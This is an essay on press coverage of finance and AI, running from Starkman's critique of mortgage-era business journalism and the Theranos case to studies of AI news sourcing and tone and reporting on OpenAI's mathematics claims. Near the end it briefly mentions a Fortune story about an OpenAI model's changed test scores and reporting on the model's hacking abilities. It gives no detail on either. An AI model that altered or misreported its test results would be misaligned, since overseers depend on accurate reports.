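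The press examined lenders' conduct more closely in the early 2000s than from 2004 to 2006. In March 2000 The New York Times and ABC News described how Lehman Brothers and other Wall Street firms supported First Alliance, a lender whose sales manual taught staff to make customers lower their guard. In 2002 the Journal reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, often helped banks fight consumers. The same year Forbes attacked the lender Household under the headline "Home Wrecker". From 2004 to 2006, the outlets mostly warned readers about house prices and risky types of loan. They also kept profiling the banks, but Starkman found almost no investigations of how particular lenders and banks did business. Subprime lending, meanwhile, grew from $200 billion in 2002 to $600 billion in 2006, when it made up a fifth of the mortgage market.

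Starkman began with a hunch that something was wrong, and his team chose the search terms and judged the stories. But he published the list and invited additions, so anyone who knew of investigations from 2004 to 2006 that he had missed could name them. He has fairly strong evidence that such investigations were scarce, but much weaker evidence about why.

### Regulators or access

In the 2009 article, Starkman put the retreat of federal regulators "first and foremost" among the causes. Between 1999 and 2004, more than half the states passed laws against predatory lending. Citigroup agreed to a $240 million settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, and a group of states won $484 million from Household. Such cases gave reporters documents and officials to quote, and press coverage encouraged further enforcement. Then federal agencies lost interest, and the Comptroller's office fought states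 that wanted to examine national banks' mortgage businesses. Starkman did not mention reporters' reliance on the institutions they cover until his closing lessons, where he wrote that "burning a bridge is hard".

His 2014 book, *The Watchdog That Didn't Bark*, gives access a much larger role. In an excerpt published in Columbia Journalism Review, *The great story* (2014), he writes that "accountability reporting got the story that access reporting missed". Resilience's *Reviewing The Watchdog That Didn’t Bark* takes this to be the book's thesis. The two arguments are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If regulators were the main cause, changing how reporters deal with executives would help only a little.

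Business reporters presumably needed access to bank executives as much in 2001 as in 2005, yet the Journal and Forbes published hard investigations in the earlier period. A constant need for access can't by itself explain why such reporting declined after 2003. If access is the cause, something must have made it matter more by then.

The retreat of federal regulators may have made it riskier for reporters to offend a bank. A reporter who can work from lawsuits and settlements loses less when a bank stops returning her calls, so these public records would work like the insider sources in the earlier worked example. Banks were also growing richer while newspapers were getting poorer, which would have added to the risk. This account combines Starkman's two explanations, but his list of published stories can't test it, because it doesn't record whom reporters interviewed, what companies threatened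 or which proposals editors turned down.

The regulatory explanation also has a problem, because state officials didn't retreat. In HuffPost's *How 9,000 Business Reporters Blew The Mother Of All Meltdowns*, the reporter Michael Hudson said that many of them were still pursuing lenders but got little attention from the press. Starkman agreed, complaining in an interview with WNYC Studios that reporters had treated a dispute over banks' subprime lending as a "ping-pong match" between Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, and the Bush administration. Evidence and officials were still available, so a lack of them can't fully explain the decline.

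Starkman attributes the missed warnings to senior editors who absorbed Washington's hostility to regulation. He told Vora, in *The Backstory*, that reporters at large newspapers have surprisingly little say over what they cover. He called his explanation speculative but added, "all I know is they didn't do this stuff after 2003."

Other causes fit the dates too. Usher (2014), in *Dean Starkman, The Watchdog That Didn’t Bark*, points to the book's account of the Journal's poor finances and its sale to News Corp. The sale came in 2007, too late to explain a decline that began in 2004, but the financial trouble could have contributed. Rising house prices also hid bad loans. Hudson explained in Columbia Journalism Review's *Audit Interview* (2008) that a borrower who couldn't keep up could take out a new loan and pay another set of fees, so the original loan didn't appear to have failed. Because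 several things changed at about the same time, a list of stories can't show how much each mattered.

### Writing for investors

Coverage of Ameriquest, for a time the largest subprime lender, suggests that access alone doesn't explain the missed warnings. Few national business reporters probably depended on interviews with its executives, so they had little to lose by investigating it. Yet when the Los Angeles Times exposed its methods in 2005, other outlets did little to follow up. Hudson thought one reason was that Ameriquest had no publicly traded shares, so the story mattered less to investors.

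Starkman's *A Narrowed Gaze* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2012) reports that stories about mergers roughly quadrupled between 1989 and 1999, from about 1,100 to 4,600, while the number of deals roughly tripled, from about 12,800 to 36,800. The Wall Street Journal's Steve Lipin broke at least 70 big merger stories in about five years. Starkman called access and accountability reporting a division of labour that had become unbalanced. He didn't accuse Lipin of being too close to his sources, since closeness is how a reporter gets such stories. Lipin later took a senior job at a corporate communications firm, the kind of move Xu found to be more common among connected reporters. Lipin also helped fund Starkman's desk at the magazine, as Starkman disclosed.

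Coverage for investors can miss abusive lending even when the reporter owes no favors to sources. Fortune treated Citigroup's 2006 profit of $21 billion, down from $25 billion in 2005, as a disappointment. A reporter could have written that from the published accounts without speaking to anyone at Citigroup. The lower profit mattered most to shareholders, but borrowers would have wanted to know where the profit came from.

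In 2018, Starkman told On the Media that nobody would have learned what was happening in the mortgage market by interviewing the heads of Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers or Goldman Sachs. Dyck and Zingales described an exchange in which a reporter knows something unflattering and leaves it out. In Starkman's version of the access argument, the reporter never learns it because she is talking to the wrong people about the wrong subject. The record fits his version better. He found many stories about banks' profits and personalities, but he did not show that the reporters knew about the fraud and kept quiet.

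### Warnings that readers ignored

Many business journalists rejected the charge. Diana Henriques of The New York Times, who had worked on the First Alliance investigation, said in November 2008 that anyone paying attention "would have gotten ample warning about this crisis from us". Chris Roush, who studies business journalism, wrote in "Unheeded Warnings", an article in American Journalism Review, that reporters had been "waving the red flag for several years".

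Starkman concedes part of this in Columbia Journalism Review. Stories about a housing bubble appeared as early as autumn 2001. In 2004 and 2005 the Journal warned about loans whose costs rose later, penalties for early repayment and falling lending standards. Starkman calls these real warnings and says regulators and lawmakers could have acted on them. He also puts the press's share of responsibility for the crisis closer to zero than to 50%.

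The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a warning. A story warning readers about adjustable-rate loans helps someone choosing a mortgage, but it doesn't alert a prosecutor that a named lender is forging signatures, and it doesn't harm the newspaper's relationship with that lender. The defence is sound for consumer advice but weak for reporting on misconduct by named lenders. Starkman also objected that many of Roush's examples dated from 2007, when it was too late, or concerned Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed mortgage companies. Hudson cited a newspaper analysis which found that those two had bought only about 3% of the subprime loans made from 2004 to 2007.

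The Los Angeles Times stories suggest that the second kind of reporting could make a difference. They helped prompt an investigation by many states, and Ameriquest agreed to pay $325 million in 2006. But subprime lending was still enormous that year. A successful investigation of the largest lender did not stop the others, which gives some support to journalists who doubt that more reporting would have prevented the crisis.

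Henriques had also criticised business news before the crisis. In 2000 she complained that the press had come to see its readers first as "consumers" and then as "investors", and that its work had narrowed as a result. Starkman later made a similar argument, though Henriques was among those who defended the coverage against him.

### Three newspapers and three crises

Starkman's list covers one boom. Knowles, Phillips and Lidberg, in *Reporting the Global Financial Crisis*, compared three: the one before the 1990 recession, the dot-com boom that ended in 2000, and the mortgage boom that ended in 2007. They collected 1,207 articles that The New York Times, The Guardian and The Sydney Morning Herald published in the two years before each crisis became obvious and the 14 months after. One of them coded the articles for scepticism, warnings, topics and the first two sources quoted, and the other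 two supervised.

The paper reports that the share of articles published before the crisis fell from 60% to 20% and then to 8%, and concludes that the press gave less and less warning. The separate figures for each newspaper, given in a note, fit that pattern less neatly.

| Crisis | Articles | Reported share before the crisis | The New York Times | The Guardian | The Sydney Morning Herald |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
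| 1990 recession | 384 | 60% | 60.4% | 26.3% | 72.3% |
| Dot-com crash | 277 | 20% | 17.4% | 12.8% | 36.1% |
| Financial crisis of 2007–08 | 546 | 8% | 17.2% | 13.8% | 17.6% |

Either the 8% overall share or the figures in the note must be wrong, because an overall share has to lie between the lowest and highest shares for the individual newspapers, and the 8% doesn't. If the note is right, The New York Times and The Guardian gave about as much early coverage to the mortgage boom as to the dot-com boom, and only the Sydney paper's share fell sharply.

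The measure also depends on what happened afterwards. Suppose a newspaper publishes 40 early articles about a boom. If it publishes 160 more after a mild crash, the early share is 40/200, or 20%. If it publishes 460 more after a catastrophe, the share is 40/500, or 8%, although readers got the same amount of warning. In the actual coverage, 20% of the dot-com articles is about 55 and 8% of the later ones is about 44, a much smaller drop than from 20% to 8%. With the shares in the note, the number of early articles in the later case would be between 75 and 96, an increase.

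The search terms differed too. For the 1990 recession they included "monetary policy", which appears in routine economic news. For the later crisis they included "collateralised debt obligations", which few general newspapers would have mentioned before 2007. Knowles and colleagues acknowledge that some of the products were opaque and the risk hard to spot. The decline since 1990 is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

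The findings about sources bear more directly on access. In all three periods, the newspapers most often quoted business people, analysts and public relations staff, and seldom quoted academics, non-profit groups or members of the public. The mix of sources was broadest around 1990. Some of the starkest warnings appeared in articles about jobs, public spending and personal finances, subjects on which a reporter has less need to speak to a bank's chief executive. But a record of whom reporters quoted can't show whether they softened their stories to keep access to those sources.

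### What people in the City said

Interviews can reveal more about motive. Tambini's *What is financial journalism for?* draws on interviews with 24 people in London and New York between November 2007 and July 2008. Some worked in public relations or regulation, and one was Starkman, so Tambini's findings aren't fully independent of Starkman's. A business editor said that public relations firms had become "the access point" and decided whether executives were available for interview. A journalist who had worked in several countries said that these firms could shut a reporter out of company briefings.

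Tambini's interviewees also described difficulties that had little to do with access. Robert Peston, the BBC's business editor, said the financial press had paid too much attention to shares and too little to debt. He had tried to explain CDOs when even the bankers who created them couldn't explain them clearly to non-specialists. An editor at a national outlet said the outlet no longer really had an investigative unit, because a month's work might produce nothing. Another editor said journalists hesitate to contradict the market for fear of looking silly. Tambini found no evidence of a collapse in ethical standards. The codes of conduct he examined dealt mainly with journalists' own share dealing and much less with scepticism.

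Aeron Davis, a professor of political communication, reached a harsher verdict after interviewing about 150 people, including journalists, analysts and fund managers. In openDemocracy's *News of the Financial Sector*, he argues that the City of London had "captured" the journalists who covered it. He gives four reasons. City leaders seldom need to reach the general public, so reporters have little to offer them. Finance had become too technical for reporters to interpret easily. Financial pages relied on advertising paid for by, and aimed at, corporate elites. Brokers' analysts, who might have offered an independent view, depended on the goodwill of the same companies. The first reason and part of the fourth concern access, while the second concerns expertise and the third concerns money.

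Davis also counted sources in 425 national newspaper articles about Granada's takeover of the hotel company Forte in 1995. Of the 501 people the articles cited, only 2.8% came from outside the City, although Forte had 80,000 employees. Just 7.1% of the articles mentioned the effect on them. Paul Manning, whom Knowles and colleagues cite, also argued that financial journalists had become too close to their sources. But journalists write takeover coverage largely for shareholders, who would want the City's views, so the 2.8% could reflect the audience as much as any dependence on sources.

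One of Davis's findings supports the case for access. Between 2004 and 2006, several people in the City told him they were very worried, and a company chairman correctly predicted the course of the crisis. Some insiders evidently saw the crisis coming. They may have been franker with an academic than they would have been with a reporter, but a reporter who had cultivated that chairman might have had a remarkable story.

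Coverage became more critical once the crisis had begun. *Being on the Field When the Game Is Still Under Way*, a study of the financial press and stock markets, cites research that places the turning point in autumn 2008, when the Financial Times in particular moved away from a "cozy co-dependence" with markets. The study also found that the pessimism of the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal was most closely correlated when markets were volatile. One possible explanation for the shift is that bankers' goodwill became much less valuable to reporters that autumn. A simpler one is that reporters' tone followed the market, both as it rose and as it fell.

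### Hudson and Tett

Critics of the coverage usually name two exceptions, Michael Hudson and Gillian Tett. Hudson came to the subject while covering poverty for The Roanoke Times in Virginia. A legal-aid lawyer suggested he look at how poor people borrow, and in 1992 a fellowship gave him a year away from daily work to do it. In 2003 he investigated Citigroup's subprime business for the small magazine Southern Exposure, drawing on more than 150 interviews and thousands of pages of contracts, lawsuits and company reports.

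Hudson and E. Scott Reckard wrote the Ameriquest stories for the Los Angeles Times. They found the story by talking to loan officers and also used court documents. One former loan agent described colleagues using a lit Coke machine as a tracing board to copy borrowers' signatures. Hudson told Columbia Journalism Review that he hadn't needed chief executives, and that access to them "might have actually hurt the search". In his view, they either didn't know what was going on or had a reason not to tell. He gave this interview while working for the Center for Responsible Lending, a critic of the industry, but his published stories support his account of the method.

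Hudson had almost no granted access, but he had plenty of insider sources. His work shows that useful inside sources may rank far below the chief executive, not that a reporter can do without inside sources altogether. He later joined the Journal and in June 2007 reported on Lehman's own lending businesses, using interviews with 25 former employees and more than 15 lawsuits. A newspaper full of access reporting could evidently publish this kind of work. But the story appeared only after the trouble had begun, and Starkman pointed out that the documents had been available for years.

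Tett covered credit markets for the Financial Times and was one of the few journalists to question them before the crash. Knowles and colleagues report that she faced suspicion for this at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Her case is harder to interpret because accounts of the missed warnings praise her work but give little detail about which bankers she spoke to or on what terms. She would have learned little from borrowers' lawsuits about CDOs, which banks sold to professional investors, so she probably relied on people who worked in that market. If so, her contact with insiders led to a warning. Starkman admired her articles on risks in the system but distinguished them from investigations that confront a single bank.

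Hudson and Tett also covered different parts of the problem. Usher, who had interviewed journalists about their work before the crisis, agrees with Starkman that the mortgage problems were visible and the banks' problems were not. A patient outsider could document the abuse of borrowers, but understanding how the resulting losses could spread through the financial system took technical knowledge and probably some help from insiders.

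### How far the comparison with AI goes

Reporters who cover AI companies have some of the same habits. Before 2008, reporters compared Lehman's profits with Goldman's and asked who was ahead. Stories about AI model launches compare benchmark scores in much the same way. A story about who leads can leave out how the companies behave, even when the reporter isn't protecting a source.

Hudson's method is harder to use on AI companies. Thousands of subprime lenders' customers had already lost money, and many of them had lawyers. Their lawsuits were public, as were the filings that described the loans behind mortgage bonds, and state officials were bringing their own cases. A reporter can use the same approach when someone harmed by an AI product sues, but no customer holds the records behind an internal safety test such as OpenAI's simulation with Astra. So the advice to ignore executives and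 read the documents is less useful for safety claims about AI than it was for mortgages.

AI companies' capability claims are easier to check than the risks in banks' loan books were, at least after a model's release, because outsiders can test the model themselves. Nobody outside a bank could test how its loans would perform when house prices fell.

AI coverage also has a different audience. Bank coverage was largely for investors, who had little interest in a private lender such as Ameriquest. AI companies attracted heavy coverage while they were still private, and their products reach people who will never own their shares. AI companies also need the public more than City leaders did, because they sell to it directly. By Davis's reasoning, that should give reporters more bargaining power, although friendly podcasts reduce it.

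The biggest difference is that people inside AI companies openly warn of danger. Before 2008, the worries of the chairman Davis interviewed did not make headlines. Jacob Coxon published his fears when he left Anthropic, and Karen Hao heard similar ones while working on her book. Interviews with insiders can therefore produce alarming stories as well as reassuring ones, so an alarming story does not prove that the reporter is independent.

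These warnings can also resemble the housing-bubble stories of 2004. A statement that AI might kill everyone names no company and describes no particular failure, so a reporter can print it without risking her next interview. A story showing that a named company ignored a specific test result or broke a promise about its safeguards would be harder to report and closer to the Ameriquest investigation.

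## Whether coverage of technology and AI is too friendly or too hostile

People who work in technology often say that reporters are biased against them, but researchers who study the coverage more often find that it repeats what companies say. Both can be true, because a reporter can write a gloomy story entirely from a company's own announcement.

### From product reviews to criticism

Before 2008, financial reporters wrote mainly for investors, and many technology reporters wrote for shoppers. In 1991 The Wall Street Journal gave Walt Mossberg a column that advised ordinary readers on which computers and programs to buy. Reviewers want a product before it goes on sale, and only the company can lend it to them, so reviewing relied on access from the start. Profiles of founders, the other staple of the technology press, required even more access. Reporters writing either kind of article had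 little reason to ask how a company affected people who weren't its customers.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's 2021 book *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* dates the shift toward critical coverage of technology companies to 2017, when reporters were examining Russian propaganda on social media and sexual harassment at technology companies. In March 2018 The Observer and The New York Times revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Their main source was Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the firm.

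Reporters kept older habits after this turn. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) draws on interviews with technology journalists in the UK. One estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Several at tabloids and online outlets had to meet traffic targets. A tabloid reporter described rewriting material others had gathered, including quotations, as "bridging the line with stealing". These reporters depended on companies for material but hardly needed access, since companies send press releases to anyone who might print them.

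### Theranos

Coverage of Theranos, a blood-testing company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, is the best-known failure of the founder profile. Holmes said her company could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In June 2014 Fortune put her on its cover. In the article, the legal affairs writer Roger Parloff wrote that Theranos offered more than 200 tests without needing a syringe. Other admiring coverage followed, and Holmes used Parloff's article to impress investors.

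Ken Auletta's profile in The New Yorker that December was also largely favourable, but it included doubts about the lack of published evidence. Auletta called Holmes's explanation of how the technology worked, which he quoted, "comically vague". In February 2015 the Stanford professor John Ioannidis pointed out in the medical journal JAMA that Theranos had been described in the business press but not in peer-reviewed research. Reporters could check this by searching the medical literature, without access to the company. Without peer-reviewed research, outsiders had no good evidence that the tests worked, though its absence didn't prove that they failed.

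Auletta's article also made a pathologist in Missouri suspicious, and he passed his doubts to John Carreyrou, an investigative reporter at The Wall Street Journal. Carreyrou found former employees who knew how the laboratory operated. He had his own blood tested by Theranos and by a conventional laboratory, and some of the results disagreed. In October 2015 he reported that at the end of 2014 Theranos was using its own device for only about 15 of its tests and running most of the others on machines bought from other companies. Theranos denied wrongdoing, and its lawyers put heavy pressure on his sources. Regulators later found serious problems at its laboratory, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

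In "How Theranos Misled Me", published in December 2015, Parloff said the company had misled him about how many tests it ran from a finger prick, but he also blamed himself for not pressing harder when its answers were opaque. He had the kind of access that defenders value, and it did not prevent the central error in his article. By his account, he believed what he heard, like the reporters in Starkman's version of the access argument, rather than hiding the truth to keep his access.

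The case also offers some support to defenders of access. Without an interview, Auletta could not have recorded the vague answer that helped start the investigation. The case counts against the simple theory that owners' financial interests determine coverage. Rupert Murdoch, who controlled the Journal's parent company, had invested about $125 million in Theranos, but he refused to intervene when Holmes asked him to stop the story.

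One famous fraud is not evidence of how often technology profiles are wrong. Studies of AI news can measure how often reporters rely on companies, but few check whether the stories were accurate.

### Who supplies AI news

In 2018 Brennen and Nielsen published *An Industry-Led Debate*, an early analysis of eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK outlets. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* gives the main results. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements or initiatives, which ranged from smartphones and running shoes to brain preservation. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of all articles. A third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior staff, compared with about 17% from universities. Reporters seldom asked whether AI was the best solution to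 the problem a product was meant to solve.

These figures describe press coverage from before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. There is also no obvious benchmark to compare them with. Companies made most of the AI products that people could use, so even a very independent press would have written about them often. The finding about unasked questions is more worrying than the 60% figure.

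Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, collected 3,560 articles that 13 popular Brazilian outlets published between July 2023 and February 2024. They used software to group articles with similar vocabulary, then read the ten most typical articles in each group. The largest group, with 1,089 articles, was about AI at work. Another 818 articles were about products, including 632 on new tools and how to use them. Of the 20 people, organisations and products named most often, 15 were connected with large technology companies.

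Product news was especially common in the two specialist technology outlets, which hardly covered AI in elections, the most prominent local AI issue elsewhere. So specialising in technology did not by itself make an outlet more critical. Hernandes and Corsi also cite research that found Brazil's technology sites each published about 50 articles a day, many of them shopping lists and football schedules meant to attract search traffic. Reporters who have to help produce that many articles have little time to investigate a company.

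Hernandes and Corsi found four days with unusually many AI articles. On the busiest, 19 of 53 articles were about the Brazilian launch of Google's chatbot Bard. Another surge followed a jump in the value of the chipmaker Nvidia. But the other two came when Brazil's electoral court set rules for AI in campaigns. Evidently, a public body could also set the agenda by doing something newsworthy. Counting how often companies are named also exaggerates their influence, because an article about a lawsuit against OpenAI mentions the company as often as one promoting its products does.

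### Which experts reporters quote

Outside experts can correct a company's account only if they are independent of it. The Reuters Institute's 2019 study counted how often the 150 most cited academic AI researchers in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US appeared in 114 news outlets from 1980 to September 2019. Those with industry ties made up 16% of the researchers and received 18.3% of the academic citations, but 64.8% of the news mentions. More than half of the researchers never appeared in the news sample.

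| | Share of academic citations | Share of news mentions |
|---|---|---|
| UK researchers with industry ties | 15% | 56.6% |
| US researchers with industry ties | 19.3% | 71.9% |

The ties may not have caused the attention. Companies' press offices promote their researchers, but companies also like to hire people who are already famous. Reporters on deadline return to anyone who has given them a good quotation before, which keeps the group of people they quote small. The study also didn't record what the researchers said, and some may have criticised the industry.

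More recent studies differ on whom reporters quote. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The Times relied mainly on these industry sources even though it had sued OpenAI only weeks earlier. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called industry staff "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". The 67% figure doesn't measure how friendly the coverage was, because it would include an engineer who criticises her employer.

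In *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) found a more even balance in Germany. In ten newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024, scientists appeared nearly as often as entrepreneurs. But they also classified speakers by what they knew, and found that people with practical experience of developing AI, often at companies, dominated. Independent assessments of how well the technology worked were scarce. Quoting a professor therefore does little to make a story more independent if the professor helped build the product.

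### The case that the press is too hostile

Technologists have complained about AI coverage for years. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that many in private companies describe it as relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Weiss-Blatt criticises what she calls the "AI panic", in which reporters emphasise possible human extinction at the expense of present-day problems. Nielsen thinks the research mostly contradicts the complaint that coverage is hostile. He cites a review of 30 studies that found largely positive evaluations of AI, but nearly all the research he discusses predates the chatbot boom.

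Coverage became darker after that. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. Coverage rose tenfold, and reporters associated AI more closely with danger and wrote more about experts and political leaders. Older studies that found friendly coverage therefore can't refute a complaint about the press today.

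Semafor reported that investors and technologists who favour rapid development accused newsrooms of taking free labour from reporters paid by AI's critics and favouring a particular ideology. Publishers also have a financial interest. In *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms*, Sulzberger expected some technology leaders to call him anti-AI and to portray his newspaper as an old institution "lashing out at the innovators". He rejected the charge, pointing to the newspaper's long record of adopting technology.

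The best recent evidence for the complaint is *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026). It compares articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American outlets were The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Washington Post and Canada's Globe and Mail. A search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" returned 48,201 articles, and filtering left 8,924 that were about AI. For comparison, Piper and Pearman took 1,000 of the rejected articles from each region.

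Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each article, wrote a one-sentence moral for the story, reduced that moral to a few keywords and rated the tone as positive, neutral or negative. People checked the keywords for 100 articles and judged 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant.

| | North America | The other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that an AI article is negative | 33.1% | 12.8% to 14.7% |
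| Estimated chance that a comparison article is negative | 40.8% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

North American articles about AI were more than twice as likely to be negative as those elsewhere, and their morals were more about risk, exploitation and greed than about progress or cooperation. But the comparison articles from North America were even more negative. Piper and Pearman conclude that the region's AI coverage is negative mostly because its press is negative in general. When they controlled for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. This evidence suggests that American reporters aren't much more hostile to AI companies than to other subjects.

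The finding about a wider habit is less certain than the one about AI coverage. The comparison articles all came from a search for AI, so they are not a sample of ordinary news. Piper and Pearman's published tone prompts are also about how an article represents AI, rather than how negative it is overall. If they used those prompts for the comparison articles, the 40.8% may partly measure passing remarks about AI. Controlling for tone is also bound to shrink the gap in cautionary morals, because a story that warns about AI will usually be counted as negative for doing so.

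A comparison between regions also cannot show that North American coverage is too negative, because some of the other outlets may be too positive about technologies that their governments promote. China Daily is state-run, and Qatar's government funds Al Jazeera. Even in North America, about two thirds of the AI articles were neutral or positive.

### Whether sceptical reporters underrated AI

Hostile coverage would be a bigger problem if it led readers to underestimate what AI could do. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is a useful test of this because it covers the last full year before interest in chatbots surged. Three trained graduate students coded 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022.

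More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and statements that AI had disappointed earlier hopes were more common than grandiose predictions. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and articles that used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, the Journal published an article co-written by Karen Hao in which researchers said it was time to reset expectations.

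The sceptics underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but many of their statements about existing products were accurate. One article described the failure of Watson, which IBM had promoted with grand promises, and later progress by other companies did not make Watson a success. About 90% of the articles focused on the present, however, and Vicsek and colleagues argue that readers who hear only about today's limits may assume those limits will last.

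But this scepticism wasn't simply hostile to AI companies. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned fears of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Reporters who doubted that AI would become very capable had little reason to warn about what very capable AI might do, so the coverage probably underrated some of the dangers as well as the promise.

### Negative stories that rely on companies

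To find out whether companies influence negative coverage, researchers need to record each story's tone separately from its origin. For every article, they could note what prompted it, who supplied the main facts and whether anyone independent checked them. A company would count as having set the agenda if its announcement prompted the article and it supplied most of the facts, even if the reporter sounded worried.

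Vicsek and colleagues recorded part of this. They noted whether each article quoted people with a stake in the AI product it discussed, and whether it emphasised the costs or the benefits of AI. The stake could be a commercial one, or that of a university researcher discussing her own system. Their percentages convert to these numbers of articles:

| Who the article quoted | Mostly costs | Neither | Mostly benefits | Total |
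|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 11 | 4 | 37 | 52 |
| People with a stake and others | 37 | 25 | 53 | 115 |
| Only others, or nobody | 29 | 7 | 5 | 41 |
| All articles | 77 | 36 | 95 | 208 |

An article's tone clearly varied with its sources. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% emphasised benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted no one with a stake. Yet 48 of the 77 mostly negative articles (62%) also quoted someone with a stake.

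The same was true of whole newspapers. The Times and the Post together published 50 articles that emphasised costs and 37 that emphasised benefits, so their coverage leaned negative. At least 67 of their 108 articles must have quoted a source with a stake, because only 41 articles across all three newspapers lacked one.

The figures don't show that the sources caused the tone. Reporters choose sources to suit the story they set out to write, seeking critics for a faulty product and its makers for a promising one. Some reporters were also more critical than their sources. Of the Times articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% still emphasised drawbacks, usually because the reporter added criticism of their own, compared with 7% at the Journal. More than half of the articles that quoted former employees of technology companies were mostly negative, as one would expect if insider sources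 offset the official account, but the sample was only 32 articles.

Quoting a person with a stake is also weaker than letting a company set the agenda, and it doesn't prove that the reporter had access, because the quotation may have come from a press release or a public speech. None of the recent studies of AI coverage described here recorded which reporters had access.

Tone is an especially poor guide to independence in AI coverage because warnings of disaster can come from the companies themselves. Lüders and colleagues quote Sam Altman's concern that the technology's development could "go quite wrong" and do significant harm to the world. An article built around that remark would sound negative, even though a chief executive had supplied its subject and main claim. Piper and Pearman's list of cautionary keywords includes "safety", "security", "trust" and "responsibility", so a story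 that simply repeated a company's promises about its safeguards could count as cautionary.

A company can also benefit from coverage that neither praises nor attacks it. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI reporting in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found more tension and uncertainty than simple hype, including comparisons with nuclear weapons. But the three newspapers treated AI's spread as unavoidable. Magalhães argues that this served large technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people who wanted to resist the technology. What reporters owe those critics is open to dispute, but a story that covers only how society should adapt to AI relies on one of the industry's main assumptions, that the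 technology's spread is unavoidable.

A measure of tone alone would not show whether a company set the agenda for a story. Axios's report on the danger of GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities relied on OpenAI's evidence, while Fortune's unflattering story about the model's changed test scores began with the reporter's own comparison of archived pages. A researcher who counted negative words might still score the two stories about the same.

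## How reporting on particular AI claims held up

This section checks whether stories were accurate, rather than friendly or hostile, by following individual claims from the first report until outsiders could judge them. The cases all concern OpenAI or Anthropic and date from 2024 to 2026. They are hand-picked, mostly because they were prominent and left a public record, so they can show how a claim goes wrong or gets corrected, but not how often. They also leave out errors that nobody noticed.

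In each case, it matters who first reported the claim, where the information came from, what a reporter could have checked that day, what proved true, and how long any correction took.

### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems, some still unsolved. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists 1,103 of them with references to published solutions, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*. In October 2025, people at OpenAI began posting about what the company's GPT-5 model had done with the list.

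eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts how the wording of one claim changed as the news spread. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, which Bloom had listed as open only because he didn't know of those papers.

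Sellke's phrase, "listed as open", was accurate. Weil changed it to "previously unsolved", which misrepresented a successful literature search as a mathematical discovery. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, and Weil later deleted his post. A reporter who had interviewed him that afternoon would probably have heard the same mistake.

A reporter could have checked the claim without OpenAI's help by asking to see one of the ten proofs, or by writing to Bloom, whose website was the only authority for calling the problems open. OpenAI backed down the same weekend. By the time Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) appeared on 20 October, a reporter could present the claim and the rebuttal together. The correction came quickly, from someone who kept the relevant records, knew the subject and had no reason to protect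 the company.

Some of the mockery understated how useful the AI had been. Finding forgotten solutions to ten problems was useful, since the person who maintains the list had missed all of them. Anyone who saw only the headlines about a smackdown and an F-minus could easily have concluded that AI had nothing to offer mathematicians.

### Results that came with proofs

That conclusion did not hold up. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps for tables with *n* rows. An exponent of 9/4 means about *n*^2.25 steps, so for *n* = 10,000 the number of steps falls from a trillion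 to a billion, ignoring constant factors. Ten days later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

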